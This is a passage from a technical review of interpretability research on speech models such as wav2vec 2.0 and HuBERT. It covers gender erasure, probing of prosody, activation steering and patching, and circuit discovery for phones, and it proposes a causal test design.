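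Erasing gender with LEACE in the early layers didn't last, because after a single further layer a linear probe could detect it almost fully again. LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can use, and a small non-linear probe could still detect gender in the erased vectors. A Transformer layer is also non-linear, so it can convert what remains into a form that a linear probe can use. The last two layers could not do this.

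The difference may come from which frames encode gender. Krishnan and colleagues probed ten evenly spaced frames from each recording. In the earlier layers, they could read gender from almost every frame. In the last four layers, they could read it only from the first and last frames, and accuracy was near chance in between. Those two frames are often silent, and Feng and colleagues similarly found that HuBERT stores speaker information in silence.

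The table gives word error rates before and after erasing gender throughout the model.

| Test speech | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.76 → 2.77 | 2.07 → 2.90 |
| TIMIT | 23.96 → 24.18 | 19.23 → 21.57 |

Krishnan and colleagues' conclusion that erasing gender information has little effect on transcription holds for wav2vec 2.0 but not for HuBERT, whose error on LibriSpeech rose by 40% in relative terms. HuBERT may use some gender information to transcribe speech, perhaps to adjust for the different formants of men and women. Alternatively, the repeated edits may have damaged something else. Erasing a random direction from every layer instead would help distinguish these explanations.

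The result clearly shows that probes can decode a property from wav2vec 2.0 even though the model's performance on its task hardly depends on that property, at least in linear form. Nobody appears to have run the same test for phones. Huo and Dunbar subtracted phoneme averages from the representations of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but only after the models had finished running, so no later layer could restore them.

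### Prosody that models encode but underuse

A model can also fail to use information that would improve its answers. In *Beyond Transcription*, a probe on Whisper's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, but Qwen2-Audio, a language model that processes audio with the same encoder, was right only 87.8% of the time when Glazer and colleagues asked it directly.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) investigated such gaps in four language models that accept audio. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different prosody, such as a sentence spoken as a question or as a statement, or in a happy or a sad voice. They first applied the language model's output matrix to its earlier layers to check whether the correct category could be read there. They then compared the model's answers when it received only a transcript, the audio, or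 a transcript plus a written description of the prosody.

The category could be decoded in eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings. In seven of those eight, the audio helped less than the written description did, or not at all. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio, a linear probe perfectly separated questions from statements in one of the late layers, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

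Peng and Nuchged then edited that late layer while the models ran. They added a direction from one category's average to the other's, much as Choi and colleagues did with voicing, but here the model itself processed the edited vector. In all 18 tests, the answers shifted in the expected direction. The share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised rose from 37% to 100%. Editing between 33 and 102 sparse features gave similar results. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, for example, the share of recognised questions rose from 3% to 100%.

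Strong edits also made the models mislabel some recordings of the opposite category, so the edits biased the models toward one answer rather than restoring their ability to tell the categories apart. The edit worked on DeSTA2.5-Audio even though the unedited model's answers did not depend on intonation at all. An effect on the output therefore shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they normally do.

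### Patching a following phone

Activation patching stays closer to what a model normally does, because it replaces an activation with one that the same model produced for another recording. In general form, with $a$ for the output of one component:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{reference}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the replacement is complete. Setting $\tilde{a}$ to zero instead is called ablation.

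*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* applies this to a phone contrast in a wav2vec 2.0 Base model fine-tuned to transcribe speech. In both "thi[m] packet" and "thi[m] leaflet", the speaker says [m] where "thin" has /n/. This change is natural before the [p] of "packet", as it is in "clean pan", but not before the [l] of "leaflet". The model transcribed the two phrases as "thin packet" and "thim leaflet".

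Pouw and colleagues stored the output of every attention head and feed-forward block while the model processed "thi[m] packet". They then ran the model on "thi[m] leaflet" and swapped in one stored output at a time to see which would change "thim" to "thin".

- In layers 1 to 5, swapping a feed-forward block's output worked at the frames of the following phone, [l] or [p]. Swapping only one of those frames had no effect, and swapping the whole word was no more effective than swapping the phone.
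- In layers 6 to 12, it worked only at the frames of "thi[m]".
- Two attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, also changed the output when Pouw and colleagues swapped their outputs at "thi[m]". Swapping just the value vectors that these heads read from the following phone had a similar effect.

Together, these results show that the early layers process the following phone at its own position in the audio, and that attention in layers 4 and 5 then carries information about it back to the [m]. The later layers turn that [m] into an "n". A probe could show that both positions contain information about the following phone, but not that the model's spelling depends on that information moving from one to the other.

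The evidence comes from single pairs of recordings. Pouw and colleagues chose pairs for which the model behaved as expected, which it didn't always do. In one of the three sentences with "thi[m] packet" it output "thim", and in one with "thi[m] leaflet" it output "thin". In several other pairs, the feed-forward blocks showed the same pattern but the important attention heads varied.

The swaps also replace everything that distinguishes [p] from [l], including voicing and manner as well as place. If the model has learned the English rule, only place should matter, so [b] or [m] should work as well as [p], and [t] should not. Swapping in activations from phrases with those sounds would show whether the model uses a phonological feature or something more specific.

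### Searching for circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task without the rest. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, searched for circuits that classify vowels, consonants and voicing in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings are single syllables from 20 English speakers. The search leaves the model's weights as they are but learns which weights and connections to switch off, by minimising

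$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards a circuit for classifying the sounds correctly, the second for reducing the rest of the network to chance accuracy when the circuit is removed, and the third for being small. The circuits for vowels and consonants kept between 3% and 8% of the weights.

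The table gives accuracy on test recordings. In the last row, both the network and the classifier have random weights.

| Network | HuBERT, 15 vowels | HuBERT, 24 consonants | wav2vec 2.0, 15 vowels | wav2vec 2.0, 24 consonants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, trained classifier | 79.8 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 48.1 |
| Circuit, trained classifier | 89.2 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Circuit, random classifier | 88.0 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 81.4 |
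| Circuit in an untrained network | 77.3 | 57.4 | 74.3 | 57.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves compact circuits for these tasks in the models. The last two rows support part of this conclusion, because for consonants, a circuit in a trained network is 24 to 28 points better than one in an untrained network.

But the network evidently also learns a lot from the search. In an untrained wav2vec 2.0, choosing which weights to keep was enough to classify 74% of vowels correctly, more than a trained classifier managed with the whole pretrained model. Wei and colleagues take the good results with a random classifier as a sign that the circuits don't depend on the classifier. Those results also show that the search can shape the network's output to fit whatever classifier it is given. A circuit that scores 30 points higher than the full model can't describe how the full model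 does the task. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may work somewhat like fine-tuning.

*CircuitTree* (2026) followed in October. It combines circuits into a transcriber for whole syllables, again using recordings from the Articulatory Index corpus.

### Which tests cover phones

An intervention is most informative about a model when the model's later layers process the change and its own output shows the effect. The tests on phones and spoken letters differ in this respect.

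| Change | Model | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting neurons, with phone neurons protected | MelHuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 | phone recognition after pruning |
| Removing sparse features for a spoken letter | HuBERT | an added classifier |
| Switching off weights and connections | HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 | an added classifier |
| Swapping activations for the following phone | wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | the model's own transcript |
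| Adding a voicing direction | WavLM | an added vocoder |

Only the activation swaps meet both conditions, but they were done in a model that had learned from transcripts. Choi and colleagues changed WavLM's vectors after the last layer, so WavLM never processed the altered vectors. None of these experiments tests how changing the phone information inside a purely self-supervised model affects its predictions for masked audio.

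### A model for such a test

The word-repeating network of Momeni and colleagues is a good template, although it receives phoneme symbols instead of audio and is not a self-supervised speech model. It has one hidden layer of 128 units and was trained on the 30,000 most frequent English words.

The researchers turned each hypothesis about how the network stores phonemes into a rule for editing its internal state $s$. To change "ant" into "ast", for example, they replaced the second phoneme:

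$$s' = s + \phi(p) \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

$x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes, $\phi(p)$ is a set of weights that depends on the position $p$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An edit counted as a success only if the part of the network that produces words, which was left unchanged, then output exactly the intended word. Before any editing, a check confirmed that the network could repeat both words correctly, so failures couldn't come from difficulty with the words themselves.

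| How the network stores position | Success, edits to invented words | Success, edits to real words |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 17% | 23% |
| The same direction, with a size that depends on position | 63% | 90% |
| A direction that shrinks and rotates with position | 72% | 93% |

The comparison is convincing because the hypotheses make different predictions about the same output. The best-performing rule also has fewer adjustable parameters than the one in the middle row, so its advantage doesn't come from greater flexibility. Its success rate on invented words rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues excluded those containing three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words. The network's code is therefore partly specific to English.

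HuBERT would suit a similar test because it already predicts a cluster for each masked frame. Researchers could mask the vowel in a recording of "tip", change the voicing of the [t] in a middle layer, and compare the predicted clusters with those for the same speaker saying "dip". Edits of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If the predictions moved towards those for "dip" only after the voicing edit, HuBERT's later layers would be responding to the edit as they do to voicing in real speech. Erasing voicing from the layer would then show whether the predictions for ordinary recordings depend on it.
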